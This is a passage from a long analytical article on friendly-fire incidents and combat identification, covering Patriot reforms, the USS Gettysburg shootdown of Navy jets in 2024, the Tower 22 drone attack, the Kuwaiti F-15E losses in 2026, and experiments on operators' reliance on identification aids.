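Britain focused its changes on its aircraft. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that each aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any type of IFF failure would trigger the cockpit warning. Both changes would help alert crews to faults like the one ZG710's crew had been unaware of. By May 2004, the Ministry of Defence was implementing them.

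The Army replaced the improvised standby rule with a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley described in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). With Weapon Safe on, an operator must explicitly agree to engage a particular track. This removes the ambiguity that led to White's death, because the operator approves a specific target rather than making a launcher available for whatever the computer has selected. It does not stop an operator from approving a target that the system has misclassified, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado.

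A new software version, Post-Deployment Build 6, was meant to fix many of the problems from the war. The Army also tested a Fire Coordination Center, a larger team at battalion level that would take over the decision to fire from the two people in a battery's control van. The results were discouraging. Hawley, who took part in the test, wrote in 2007 that fratricides like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent", as were lost tracks and network failures that could lead to them. The test unit had completed its training events without reaching the required level of performance. This makes it harder to judge the new software and command post, since skilled crews might have done better with them, though the crews in 2003 had also been poorly trained.

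The Army made training more realistic by introducing incidents like those of 2003 and teaching operators how to question the system's classifications. Hawley's team also demonstrated a course in which experienced operators coached trainees through difficult cases. Units could then obtain more of the training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. It also kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they could become experts.

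Operator training was still a problem in later tests. DOT&E's *Patriot* covers the test, from May 2012 to January 2013, of the next major software version, Build 7. The report concluded that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements, as tests of two earlier versions had also found. Before the Build 7 test, the Army had transferred many of the test unit's experienced operators to units that were about to deploy.

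Patriot performed well when testers fired at known targets. In five flight tests in the 2013 financial year, it intercepted four ballistic missiles and three cruise missiles. These tests showed that it could hit enemy missiles, but showed less about whether it could avoid firing on friendly aircraft. A decade after the war, DOT&E was still asking the Army to test Patriot in large exercises with many types of aircraft, and to conduct a flight test against an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for.

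The Defense Science Board had expected some of the solution to come from MEADS, a joint American and European system with better links to other air defences and radars that covered all directions. MEADS was supposed to replace Patriot by about 2015, but the Pentagon decided not to field it, and American involvement in its development ended in 2013.

In 2017, Hawley credited the Army with accepting that Patriot "is not always right" and with adding more oversight of decisions to fire. But mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. His earlier reports had called for better training and more human control, but he now doubted that even well-trained people could reliably supervise such a system, because they would have to stay alert through long uneventful periods and then understand an unfamiliar situation within seconds.

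He wanted to keep automatic firing, since a large missile attack could overwhelm people who had to approve every shot. But he wanted crews to learn from experience when they could trust the system and when they needed to check it. This is hard to achieve in wartime because a battery may face both a sky crowded with friendly aircraft and an incoming missile on the same night.

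## USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet just after its two crew ejected, and the second narrowly missed the other. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Iran-backed rebels in Yemen.

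Gettysburg used Aegis, the same combat system as Vincennes, and had recently undergone a major modernisation. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* called Gettysburg the most advanced operational ship of its class. Unlike the crew of Vincennes, who misread accurate data, the crew of Gettysburg received data that faults had already degraded.

The Navy released its 152-page command investigation report in December 2025. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded a different carrier strike group, oversaw the investigation. The Navy blacked out many of the report's conclusions, and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) describes it as the most heavily redacted of four reports on the Truman deployment.

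### The night of the shootdown

Truman's strike group had entered the Red Sea about a week earlier. Gettysburg, which was in charge of the group's air defence, had been operating elsewhere and arrived only on 18 December. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

On the evening of 21 December, at about 17:00 Greenwich time, the group launched its first strikes on Yemen. The Houthis responded sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports, citing a US official, that the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* reports that the group's ships and aircraft spent several hours on the defensive.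 The threat was real, and it was the same kind that the crew later thought they saw.

Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, and he called his superiors to voice concern. The air wing's air-defence briefing also had not received full approval or reached every unit involved.

The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that, as the jets returned, a new team was taking over in the cruiser's combat information centre, the room from which the crew controls its sensors and weapons. The ship's IFF system was malfunctioning, and so was the radar on the E-2D Hawkeye, the carrier's airborne early-warning aircraft. Gettysburg's helicopter was landing, so the crew had to reduce the coverage of the ship's main radar, which can harm a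 nearby helicopter. Full coverage returned only shortly before the shooting.

People on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed, much as the F-15 pilots over Iraq in 1994 had believed no friendly helicopters were in the zone. The two Super Hornets appeared as "unknown", and the team took them for missiles.

Gettysburg fired at 23:25 Greenwich time (02:25 in Yemen). The first jet had been refuelling other aircraft and was approaching the carrier to land. Its crew watched the missile rise and assumed it was chasing a drone they had also been looking for. When it turned towards them, they ejected. The pilot heard the missile explode as he hung from his parachute.

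About a minute later, the cruiser fired at a second jet, which had recently refueled from the first. The second jet's pilot used his afterburners to outrun the missile and told his weapons officer to wait one more second before ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. The cruiser also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

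At 23:25, a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed blue symbols, which mark friendly forces, on what the group had been treating as a cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer who monitors the fight for the admiral, did not order a halt for almost five minutes. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigators concluded the admiral should have stopped the second shot. That was a lot to expect, since he had only about a minute between the launches. The rest of the delay is harder to excuse, because a third jet was still at risk.

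### Link 16 and Cooperative Engagement Capability

Soon after the shootdown, DW pointed out that ships in a battle group stay linked by radar and radio, which made the mistake puzzling. Gettysburg had two data networks that should have helped its crew recognise the jets.

On Link 16, a ship that has identified an aircraft as friendly can share the track and its identity with other participants. Each participant also broadcasts its own position and identity in a message the Navy calls Precise Participant Location and Identification (PPLI), so a Super Hornet on Link 16 transmits its identity without being challenged first.

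With Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), ships and Hawkeye aircraft share their radar measurements rather than finished tracks, and their computers merge these measurements into a single track for each object. A ship that has switched off part of its radar for a helicopter landing can then keep following an aircraft that another ship's radar still detects.

Neither network replaces IFF, and the computer still has to match each IFF reply to a track. If their positions or times differ too much, the computer does not link them, and the track stays unknown even though the aircraft answered correctly.

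### The faults

Several sailors told the investigators that Gettysburg's IFF system failed often and in different ways. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes their list of the failures, which is in Navy shorthand.

The first fault was "stale IFF video", meaning that the marks IFF replies make on a display were out of date. An operator may then see a reply where an aircraft used to be and nothing where it is now.

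The display also sometimes failed to show Mode 5 replies, so an aircraft could answer the challenge correctly and still appear to the operator as a missile would.

IFF replies also did not always match CEC's merged tracks. An operator could therefore have a valid reply and an unknown track with no sign that both came from the same jet. On Vincennes, an operator made the opposite error and attributed a reply from elsewhere to the airliner.

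The last item was "spiral tracks", which presumably means that the plotted path curled away from the aircraft's real one. That would make the plotted path harder to match with anything.

All these faults were intermittent, which made them more dangerous in one respect than constant faults, because crews can keep trusting a display that usually works.

The investigators also found that Link 16's performance on Gettysburg was "noticeably degraded" in the weeks and hours before the shooting. That night it was down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00. It had been back for more than two hours when the cruiser fired, so this outage does not directly explain the missing identities. But the outage covered much of the time when commanders were changing the jets' tasks, and may have left the cruiser's crew with a poorer idea of who was flying.

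The report also lists an unspecified problem with the PPLI messages. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, offered a possible explanation in early 2025 in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote that the part of Aegis that processes identities had been delivered with serious faults that the crew had not been told about. PPLI messages, Mode 5 replies and reports from the ship's electronic-warfare equipment could all get stuck in it. He also repeated a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16 at all. A silent jet and a stuck message would look the same on the cruiser. The blue symbols that the lawyer saw suggest that the jets' identity was available somewhere in the group, which makes a fault on the cruiser more likely.

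Eyer also described a safeguard that should have stopped the launch. According to him, the ship automatically sends a Mode 5 challenge before it fires a missile and cannot fire at a target that gives a valid reply, and Super Hornets carry Mode 5. If he is right that the software could delay the replies, this last check before firing depended on the same faulty processing as the display.

Eyer's article needs some caution, because he wrote it before the investigation was public and did not name his sources. The report confirmed his account of the helicopter landing and the problems with IFF and PPLI, and a Navy official later said that the IFF fault was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". Other parts are less certain, such as his claim that CEC was down that night. The sailors described IFF replies failing to match CEC tracks, which implies that CEC was running at least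 some of the time, though the two accounts could describe different days.

### Known to some, but not to those deciding

Early in the deployment, the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the system that lets Gettysburg work with other units, according to Business Insider. The problems affected identification, track sharing and weapons coordination. Many of the ship's sailors knew that IFF often failed. The strike group had left these failures largely unaddressed, and information about them did not travel properly up the chain of command.

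The sailors on duty when the cruiser fired did not know that IFF was not working, which The Washington Times (2025) connects to the recent change of watch. The investigators attributed the error partly to an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

This ignorance mattered because a missing reply is weaker evidence of a missile when friendly replies often go missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew thinks a new track has a 1 in 10 chance of being a missile, so the odds are 1 to 9. A missile never replies. If the display misses 2 per cent of friendly replies, a missing reply multiplies the odds by 1/0.02, or 50, to 50 to 9, and the chance of a missile rises to about 85 per cent. If the display misses half of friendly replies, the odds only double, to 2 to 9, and the chance is about 18 per cent.

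A missing IFF reply can therefore be strong evidence that a contact is not friendly, or almost no evidence, depending on whether the equipment works. Gettysburg's operators treated the missing reply as if their equipment were working. They also believed that every jet had landed, which made a missile seem more likely before they checked for a reply.

Breaking Defense reports that the investigators criticised crew members for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Such reliance fits the definition of automation bias, but the operators on duty could hardly allow for a fault that nobody had told them about. The criticism applies more fairly to those who knew that IFF was unreliable and did not tell others.

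### Signs that the jets were friendly

The cruiser's crew had other information besides IFF. The investigation found that "multiple data points" should have shown them that the aircraft were friendly, according to The Washington Times. The most obvious clue was that the jets were returning from a mission and the first was on its way to land on the carrier. A crew that knew the return plan would have expected aircraft there.

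Eyer gives more specific details, none of which the Navy has publicly confirmed. He writes that at least one operator on Gettysburg received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter landed. After the crew restored full radar coverage, the ship detected the jet again and someone misidentified it as an incoming missile. If this is correct, the crew had identified the jet but lost the identification when they lost the track.

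He wrote that a second operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking. The report got stuck in the software, a problem the Navy's engineers had known about since 2021. He also wrote that a woman who knew the jet was friendly said so on the air-defence radio circuit, but not forcefully or often enough for anyone to act on it.

These examples show that, even with the software faults, people had enough information to prevent the shooting and could have shared it by voice. The investigators also concluded that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent it. They said the sailors had failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up insistently when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake.

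But a correct report that the aircraft were friendly may have been harder to pick out from other reports during the attack than it is in hindsight. TWZ reports confusion about what the cruiser was shooting at and says calls to cease fire were ignored or not heard. The carrier and the cruiser also gave the aircrews conflicting information.

### Seven days in forty-five

Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the 45 days before the shooting with the strike group whose air defence it ran. Over the whole deployment, the cruiser and the carrier were apart for nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea.

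They had not trained together much before leaving home either. The Navy had planned ten days of exercises at sea for the whole group but cut them to two because it was short of tankers on the US East Coast. A strike group official told the investigators that the group had just moved down a list of tasks, without time to find out what did not work and try something else.

Gettysburg's crew also took no part in planning the strikes of 21 December. According to passages quoted by The Aviationist, members of the watch team did not understand the timing of the operation, how the jets would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond. This helps explain why they wrongly believed all the aircraft were back on the carrier. Better data could have corrected that belief, but it was not a software error.

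Eyer also claimed that the cruiser's performance in pre-deployment training would once have counted as failing. He thought the Navy had certified it anyway because it had too few such ships. The Navy's findings partly support his criticism. The report describes the proficiency of watch teams on the ship and in the wider force as "deficient", but that does not show what standard Gettysburg met before it sailed.

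The investigators also suspected that fatigue and other "physiological and psychological factors" had made it harder for the team to understand what was happening. The crew had been fighting off real attacks for hours, and then a new watch took over.

### The captain's decision

The report concluded that Hodges's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, or "neither reasonable nor prudent" in the wording most outlets quote. The investigators added that earlier decisions, "both in and beyond his control", had constrained him. He had lost situational awareness, and his team could not help him regain it.

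Whether the judgement is fair depends on whether "available" means what Hodges knew when he fired or what he could have known by asking. The judgement seems harsh on the first reading, because he faced an unidentified contact soon after missile attacks, his team believed it was another missile, and he apparently had no warning that IFF had failed. It is much easier to defend on the second reading, which the investigators took. They wrote that he had been able to understand and reduce the effects of both the faulty equipment and the poorly prepared watch teams.

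A captain is responsible for finding out whether his ship's IFF works, especially on a night when friendly jets are returning. It is reasonable to blame Hodges on this basis, but the blame applies more to his decisions over the preceding days and weeks than to the one he made in the last minute.

He left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times says this happened at the end of a standard two-year tour. Navies also use "relieved" for an ordinary handover, so his departure does not show that the Navy punished him. A senior officer said there had been "accountability actions" for everyone involved but refused to describe them.

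Hodges's superiors also accepted some blame. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the group's equipment and lack of proficiency. He thought an accurate assessment would have encouraged people to ask more questions and back each other up better.

### Human fault and faulty equipment

The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), focuses mostly on people. It cites too little joint training, too little forceful backup and a lack of cohesion in the strike group. It does not mention IFF, CEC or Link 16, so anyone who read only the summary would probably conclude that the systems worked properly and gave good information to a crew that performed badly. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures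 contributed, although the same article describes malfunctions in the ship's IFF and the Hawkeye's radar.

The full report does not support that conclusion. Its finding against the captain lists the "deficient condition" of the IFF and Link 16 equipment among the circumstances. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, told Task & Purpose that these faults meant the ship was not tracking aircraft properly and might misidentify them. He also thought the watch teams were inadequately trained and the order to fire was inappropriate.

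The Navy's spending after the shootdown is further evidence that the equipment contributed to it, since the Navy would have had less reason to pay for software fixes if it thought only the crew was at fault. By December 2025, it had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, and officials said they were working with contractors to fix the IFF software throughout the fleet. The Navy had also started 15 training initiatives.

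However, the software fault alone was probably not enough to cause the shootdown. More than 30 American warships took part in the sustained fighting in the Red Sea, and the IFF problem was widespread, yet Business Insider describes Gettysburg's mistake as the most serious friendly-fire incident of the campaign. Other crews may have coped better with the fault, but they may also have been luckier, since few would have had a helicopter landing, a change of watch and a failing Hawkeye radar just as their own jets returned from a first strike.

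The crew would probably have seen that the jets were friendly if their display had worked. If they had understood the plan better, they could have expected the jets even with a blank display. Either would probably have prevented the shootdown, so the faulty equipment matters but does not excuse the crew.

The Gettysburg case also differed from the Patriot shootdowns in who or what misidentified the aircraft. In 2003, Patriot's software displayed the Tornado as a missile, and the operators accepted it. On Gettysburg, the accounts suggest that the software failed to identify the jets as friendly, leaving them "unknown", and that people decided they were missiles and chose to fire.

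The case is poor evidence for replacing the crew with an automatic system. Eyer wrote that ships under attack that night had to destroy anything they had not positively identified as friendly. As in the Vincennes case, a machine following the same orders would probably have fired too. But the crew had options outside the software, such as calling the carrier to ask whether any of its jets were still in the air.

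## Drones and allied jets in crowded airspace, 2024 to 2026

Gettysburg's crew shot at friendly jets on a night when real missiles and drones had been flying towards the ships. Attack drones make this kind of mistake more likely because they fly low and slowly through airspace shared with friendly aircraft, many of which are now drones too. In January 2024, soldiers at an American base in Jordan missed an enemy drone while watching one of their own come in to land. In March 2026, during an Iranian drone attack on Kuwait, a Kuwaiti fighter pilot apparently shot down three American jets.

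### The attack on Tower 22

At about 05:35 on 28 January 2024, a drone hit the living quarters of Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan near the borders with Syria and Iraq. It killed three soldiers and wounded more than 70 people. The US government blamed militias backed by Iran.

The first explanation for the deadly drone strike in Jordan was a mix-up between two drones. Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, cited two unnamed officials who said a US drone was returning to the base as the enemy drone flew in at low altitude. Troops might have confused the two, so nobody tried to shoot the attacker down. A New York Times article, reprinted as The Nightly's *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*, reported the confusion as a preliminary finding rather than a possibility.

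About a week later, a defence official who knew the military's initial assessment contradicted this, according to a Washington Post report that UAS Vision reposted. The official said US forces had probably not detected the drone, perhaps because it flew so low. If so, they could not have mistaken it for a friendly drone.

The Army's later investigation didn't uphold either version, judging by the Washington Post's account in Stars and Stripes (2025). Shortly after 04:00, the base received an intelligence report that militias were discussing a drone attack online. The second-in-command told the watch team to stay vigilant. At 05:30 the team was watching a US drone finish a surveillance flight. A minute later, an unknown object appeared on radar, approaching from the south. The team kept watching the US drone and kept the base's powerful surveillance camera on it. The unknown object was an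 enemy drone, and it struck four minutes after it appeared.

The investigators blamed the team's "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". So the radar did detect something, but nobody seems to have mistaken it for the returning friendly drone. That drone contributed by holding the crew's attention. A better IFF system would not necessarily have prevented the failure, because someone still has to look at the unknown track.

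The soldiers told investigators that they had not seen the drone on their screens. They described two objects that they took for birds or considered too far away to matter. Either one of these was the attacking drone and they misclassified it, or they missed the drone entirely. The base's radars could not classify an object as a drone, so the screen would not have helped them tell a drone from a bird. The soldiers also had an interest in saying that they had seen nothing threatening. The Army withheld more than half of the 4,500-page report, and the released part does not show which mistake they made.

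Either way, this was a missed hostile, and the usual trade-off between missing an enemy and firing on a friend does not excuse it very well. The crew only had to be worried enough to wake people up and send them to the bunkers, which takes less certainty than firing, and a false alarm would have meant some lost sleep. An unknown object heading for the base 90 minutes after a warning of a drone attack seems like enough reason to do that. But soldiers soon ignore the alarm if a base sounds it for every bird, and it isn't public how often unknown objects appeared on those screens.

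The crew also had few other options. Tower 22 had electronic equipment for disabling drones or pushing them off course, but nothing that could shoot one down, so the early statement that nobody tried to shoot down the drone was rather misleading. Four months earlier, Army Central, the regional headquarters, had refused the base an air defence system because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it for training. It had also refused the base a radar that was better at detecting drones. The investigators nevertheless faulted the base's own leaders for underestimating the risk.

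An enlisted soldier rather than an officer led the night shift, and the crew was exhausted and "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". The Army later cut the night shift from twelve hours to eight, sent more leaders to the base and increased training. It told one victim's family that four officers faced disciplinary action.

The investigation did not determine whether the timing was luck. The attackers may have worked out that the base could not see incoming threats well whenever a drone landed, and programmed theirs to arrive then.

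### Drones without transponders

A large military drone can carry the same IFF equipment as a crewed aircraft, but many small drones carry none. An IFF transponder needs power and antennas, so it reduces a battery-powered drone's flying time or payload. It also raises the price of a drone that its owners expect to lose. The encrypted modes need a secret key, which the enemy could capture because small drones often come down where the enemy can pick them up. Replies from hundreds of drones would also crowd a radio channel that busy airspace can already overload.

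When friendly drones carry no transponders, a missing reply is not evidence of an enemy. In the invented example for Gettysburg, a missing reply multiplied the odds of a missile by 50 when the equipment worked well. If every friendly drone is silent, the multiplier is 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

Forces therefore depend largely on procedural identification. Drone units tell neighbouring units, air defence crews and jammer operators where and when they will fly, and the others hold fire or switch off their jammers for that time. Soldiers who see an unexpected drone can ask over the radio whether anyone nearby owns it. In Ukraine this takes much coordination, because both armies fly very large numbers of small drones. The two armies often use the same commercial models, so soldiers can't tell whose drone it is by recognising the model.

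Coordination fails if one operator leaves out even one person with a weapon. On 26 February 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, close to the Mexican border. Lawmakers quoted in Funk and Toropin's *Our heads are exploding* (2026) said the drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection, another US agency. The agencies' joint statement called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it was in military airspace, but did not explain why it had seemed to be a threat.

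Two weeks earlier, Customs and Border Protection had itself fired an anti-drone laser near Fort Bliss. The laser hit nothing, but the agency had not coordinated with the Federal Aviation Administration, which closed the airspace around El Paso for several hours. Three senior Democrats in Congress blamed the later shootdown on the Trump administration's "incompetence", saying it had sidestepped a bipartisan bill to train drone operators and improve communication between the agencies. They had a political interest in saying so, but poor communication is the most likely explanation when one part of a government shoots down another's drone over its own territory.

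The soldiers at Fort Hancock had some reason for suspicion. Officials told Congress that they had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, or about 150 a day. Drug cartels routinely use drones there for smuggling and watching the Border Patrol. But an unknown drone there could also belong to the Border Patrol's parent agency, and a phone call could probably have established whose this one was.

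Mistakes like this one kill no one on board, because a drone has no crew. If a commander counts only deaths, shooting at every unidentified drone looks sensible unless the "drone" might be a crewed aircraft or a crewed aircraft is flying close by.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at countries around the Gulf. On 1 March, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. According to an Army investigation described in Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), radar never detected the drone and no alarm sounded. Misidentification therefore played no part, because operators had no track to identify.

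At 07:03 the next morning, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026) places the shootdown over Al Jahra, where people filmed one of the jets spinning towards the ground on fire. All six crew members ejected and survived. Iran claimed to have shot down the jets, but US Central Command announced the same day in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had done so by mistake and that Kuwait had acknowledged it.

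The statement did not specify whether "air defences" meant missile batteries or fighters. After the events of 2003, a Patriot missile was an obvious possibility. New Lines Magazine wrote that the "general consensus" pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot missile, though it also mentioned a Wall Street Journal report that blamed a fighter. The magazine treated the loss as a warning about AI in weapons.

Other reports also blamed a fighter. On 3 March, people familiar with the case said that ground fire was no longer the leading theory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. Three sources told The Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace, according to Rogoway's (2026) summary in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down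 Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*.

These reports agree, but both rely on unnamed people describing early findings, and those may be the same people. The damage to the jet is evidence that depends less on them. The jet in the video had lost both tail fins, which suggests a hit from behind. A former fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six crew members also suggested a heat-seeking missile with a fairly small warhead. Rogoway agreed that large ground-launched missiles usually do more damage, though he did not rule them out. Small heat-seeking missiles can also be fired from the shoulder, so the damage is consistent with a missile from the F/A-18 but doesn't prove that the F/A-18 fired. A missile from the F/A-18 is still clearly the best-supported explanation.

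A US official told the Journal that the F/A-18's pilot had mistakenly launched the three missiles, according to NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*. An F/A-18 has no equivalent of Patriot's automatic mode. If this account is correct, the Kuwait case would be a poor example of a weapon choosing its own target.

But the pilot who launched the missiles may not have been the first to label the jets as hostile. A ground controller could have directed him to them, a data link could have shown them as enemies, or he could have found them himself while looking for drones. It is not publicly known which of these happened, so software may still have contributed to the mistake.

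The pilot should normally have had two chances to recognise the jets as friendly. The former fighter pilot said that a pilot on an air defence mission first challenges an unknown aircraft by IFF, then flies closer to identify it by eye if no friendly reply comes back. He found the incident "perplexing" because allied pilots learn procedures meant to prevent such mistakes, and he said an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. He also said that even a missing reply would not have justified firing unless the jets had shown hostile intent. He was describing normal practice, but Kuwait has not published the orders its pilots had that morning.

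It is also unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. All three transponders are unlikely to have failed independently. If each had a hypothetical 5 per cent chance of failing, that would happen on about one such flight in 8,000. If the Kuwaiti pilot sent a challenge and saw no replies, a single cause is more likely, such as a wrong code shared by all three jets, a decision to fly with transponders off or a fault in his own interrogator. He may also never have sent a challenge.

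A short-range missile fired from behind would usually mean that the F/A-18 pilot was close, and it was daylight. He may still have misidentified the jets by sight, as happened with the Black Hawks in 1994. The F-15E crews may have had no warning because, as Rogoway pointed out, a heat-seeking missile gives off no radar signal for its target to detect. Even if the F/A-18 had used its radar, the Americans might not have thought it threatening, because they knew that Kuwaiti fighters were nearby hunting drones.

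The Kuwaitis had good reason to expect an attack. CENTCOM said Iran was using aircraft as well as missiles and drones, so a crewed Iranian jet was a real possibility. The attack that had just got through at Port Shuaiba had also shown the danger of missing one. In training, air defence gunners became quicker to judge aircraft hostile after a simulated attack. The same may have happened to this pilot, but there is no public evidence about the pilot's state of mind.

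If one pilot shot down all three jets, he probably made one wrong identification and acted on it three times. He could have checked again before each launch, but he would have had little reason to if he already believed he had found a group of enemy aircraft.

No official findings have settled any of this. Air Data News noted that neither CENTCOM nor Kuwait's defence ministry had confirmed which aircraft or weapon was involved. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged in the war. Its entry for the three jets, seven months after the shootdown, still repeats only CENTCOM's report of friendly fire. It attributes none of the other aircraft's loss or damage to friendly fire.

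### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 crashed in Omani waters near the Strait of Hormuz, and rescuers recovered the pilot in good condition. The cause is not established. The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter jet* cites several American outlets whose unnamed sources said investigators were considering friendly fire. Arab News' *Iran’s military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash* reports that Iran's military said another American F-16 had shot the jet down by mistake, and that the Iranian news agency Mehr first credited Iran's own forces, then withdrew the claim.

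ABP Live's *US Probes F-16 Crash Near Strait Of Hormuz As Possible Friendly Fire* relays a CNN report that US intelligence had seen no flashes on the ground from an Iranian launch. Intercepted messages also showed Iranian officials asking one another who had hit the jet. Both findings make an Iranian shot less likely, but US officials had not ruled one out. President Trump said the aircraft might have had a technical problem.

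## Experiments on human and machine identification

In experiments with simulated targets, researchers know which targets are friends, so they can change one condition at a time and count the mistakes. Investigators can't rerun a real incident this way, for example to find out whether the crew of the USS Gettysburg would have held fire with a working IFF display.

An experiment can measure how well people identify targets alone, how well machines do alone, or how well people do with a machine's advice. Much of the published work measures the last of these. The three are easy to confuse, but their results can differ, because people may ignore advice from a good machine, and a mediocre machine can still help someone who would otherwise be guessing.

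### An aid that recognises only friends

*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises research by Canada's defence research agency on how infantry soldiers tell friend from enemy. One device the agency studied combines an interrogator on a soldier's rifle with transponders on his comrades' helmets. The interrogator sends a laser challenge towards the target, and a friend's helmet replies. As with IFF on aircraft, a missing reply doesn't prove that the target is an enemy.

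Wang and Jamieson of the University of Toronto, with Hollands of the agency, used a simulated version to test whether people rely on such an aid more sensibly when they know how reliable it is. They first had to work out how to measure sensible reliance. Counting how often people follow an aid isn't enough, because they should follow a reliable aid more often than an unreliable one.

They used signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell enemies from friends (sensitivity) from how ready that person is to fire (response bias). Both are calculated from the hit rate *H*, the share of enemies the person shoots, and the false-alarm rate *A*, the share of friends. The usual formulas are

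*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*A*) for sensitivity, and

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*A*)] for bias,

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A person with a higher *d′* discriminates better, and one with a *c* below zero is readier to fire.

Suppose one soldier shoots 90 per cent of enemies and 10 per cent of friends, while another shoots 98 per cent of enemies and 31 per cent of friends. Both have a *d′* of about 2.6, so they are equally good at telling the two apart. They differ in *c*, their threshold for firing, which is 0 for the first soldier and about −0.8 for the second. The second soldier shoots friends about three times as often only because he needs less evidence before he fires, so training him to recognise uniforms would not address the cause.

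The best bias depends on how harmful each kind of error is and what share of targets are enemies, as in the firing rule given earlier. It also depends on how reliable the aid is. When friends rarely fail to reply, silence is stronger evidence of an enemy, as in the invented example for Gettysburg, so people should be readier to fire at a silent target. By comparing people's actual bias with the best one, Wang and her colleagues could tell whether people relied on the aid too much or too little.

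Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability on their own. When the researchers told them the true figure, they trusted and relied on the aid appropriately. Bryant also reports that people who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief and reliance were not strongly related. He concludes that belief affects reliance through trust. Much of this pattern could follow from arithmetic alone. If belief correlates with trust at 0.5 and trust with reliance at 0.5, and nothing else connects belief and reliance, they correlate at only 0.25.

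The team then tested different ways of displaying the aid's reliability. Participants were better at telling friends from enemies when a graphic faded as the aid became less reliable. They relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability appeared in the same display as the identification rather than in a separate one. In another experiment, changing how the aid was activated and how it gave its answer affected trust but generally not reliance, so operators' stated trust in a system may be a poor predictor of how they will use it.

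These results are relevant to Gettysburg, where the sailors on watch did not know that IFF was failing. Telling them would probably have helped. But Wang and her colleagues gave their participants a correct figure, which a crew with an intermittent fault may not have.

### When the information arrives late

In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) compared the rifle interrogator with a hand-held display of friendly soldiers' positions, known as blue-force tracking. Twenty-four people played an infantry soldier in a first-person simulation and tried to shoot only enemies. Each played under three conditions: with no aid, with the interrogator and with the position display. When they used the interrogator, a blue light on the simulated rifle meant the target was a friend, and no light meant only that the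 target had not been recognised as one.

Participants shot significantly fewer friends with either aid than without one, and slightly more enemies, although they already shot most enemies without an aid. The two aids were about equally effective overall. However, participants were inclined to hold fire when they had the interrogator or no aid, and inclined to shoot when they had the position display. Perhaps they assumed that a figure missing from the display was an enemy.

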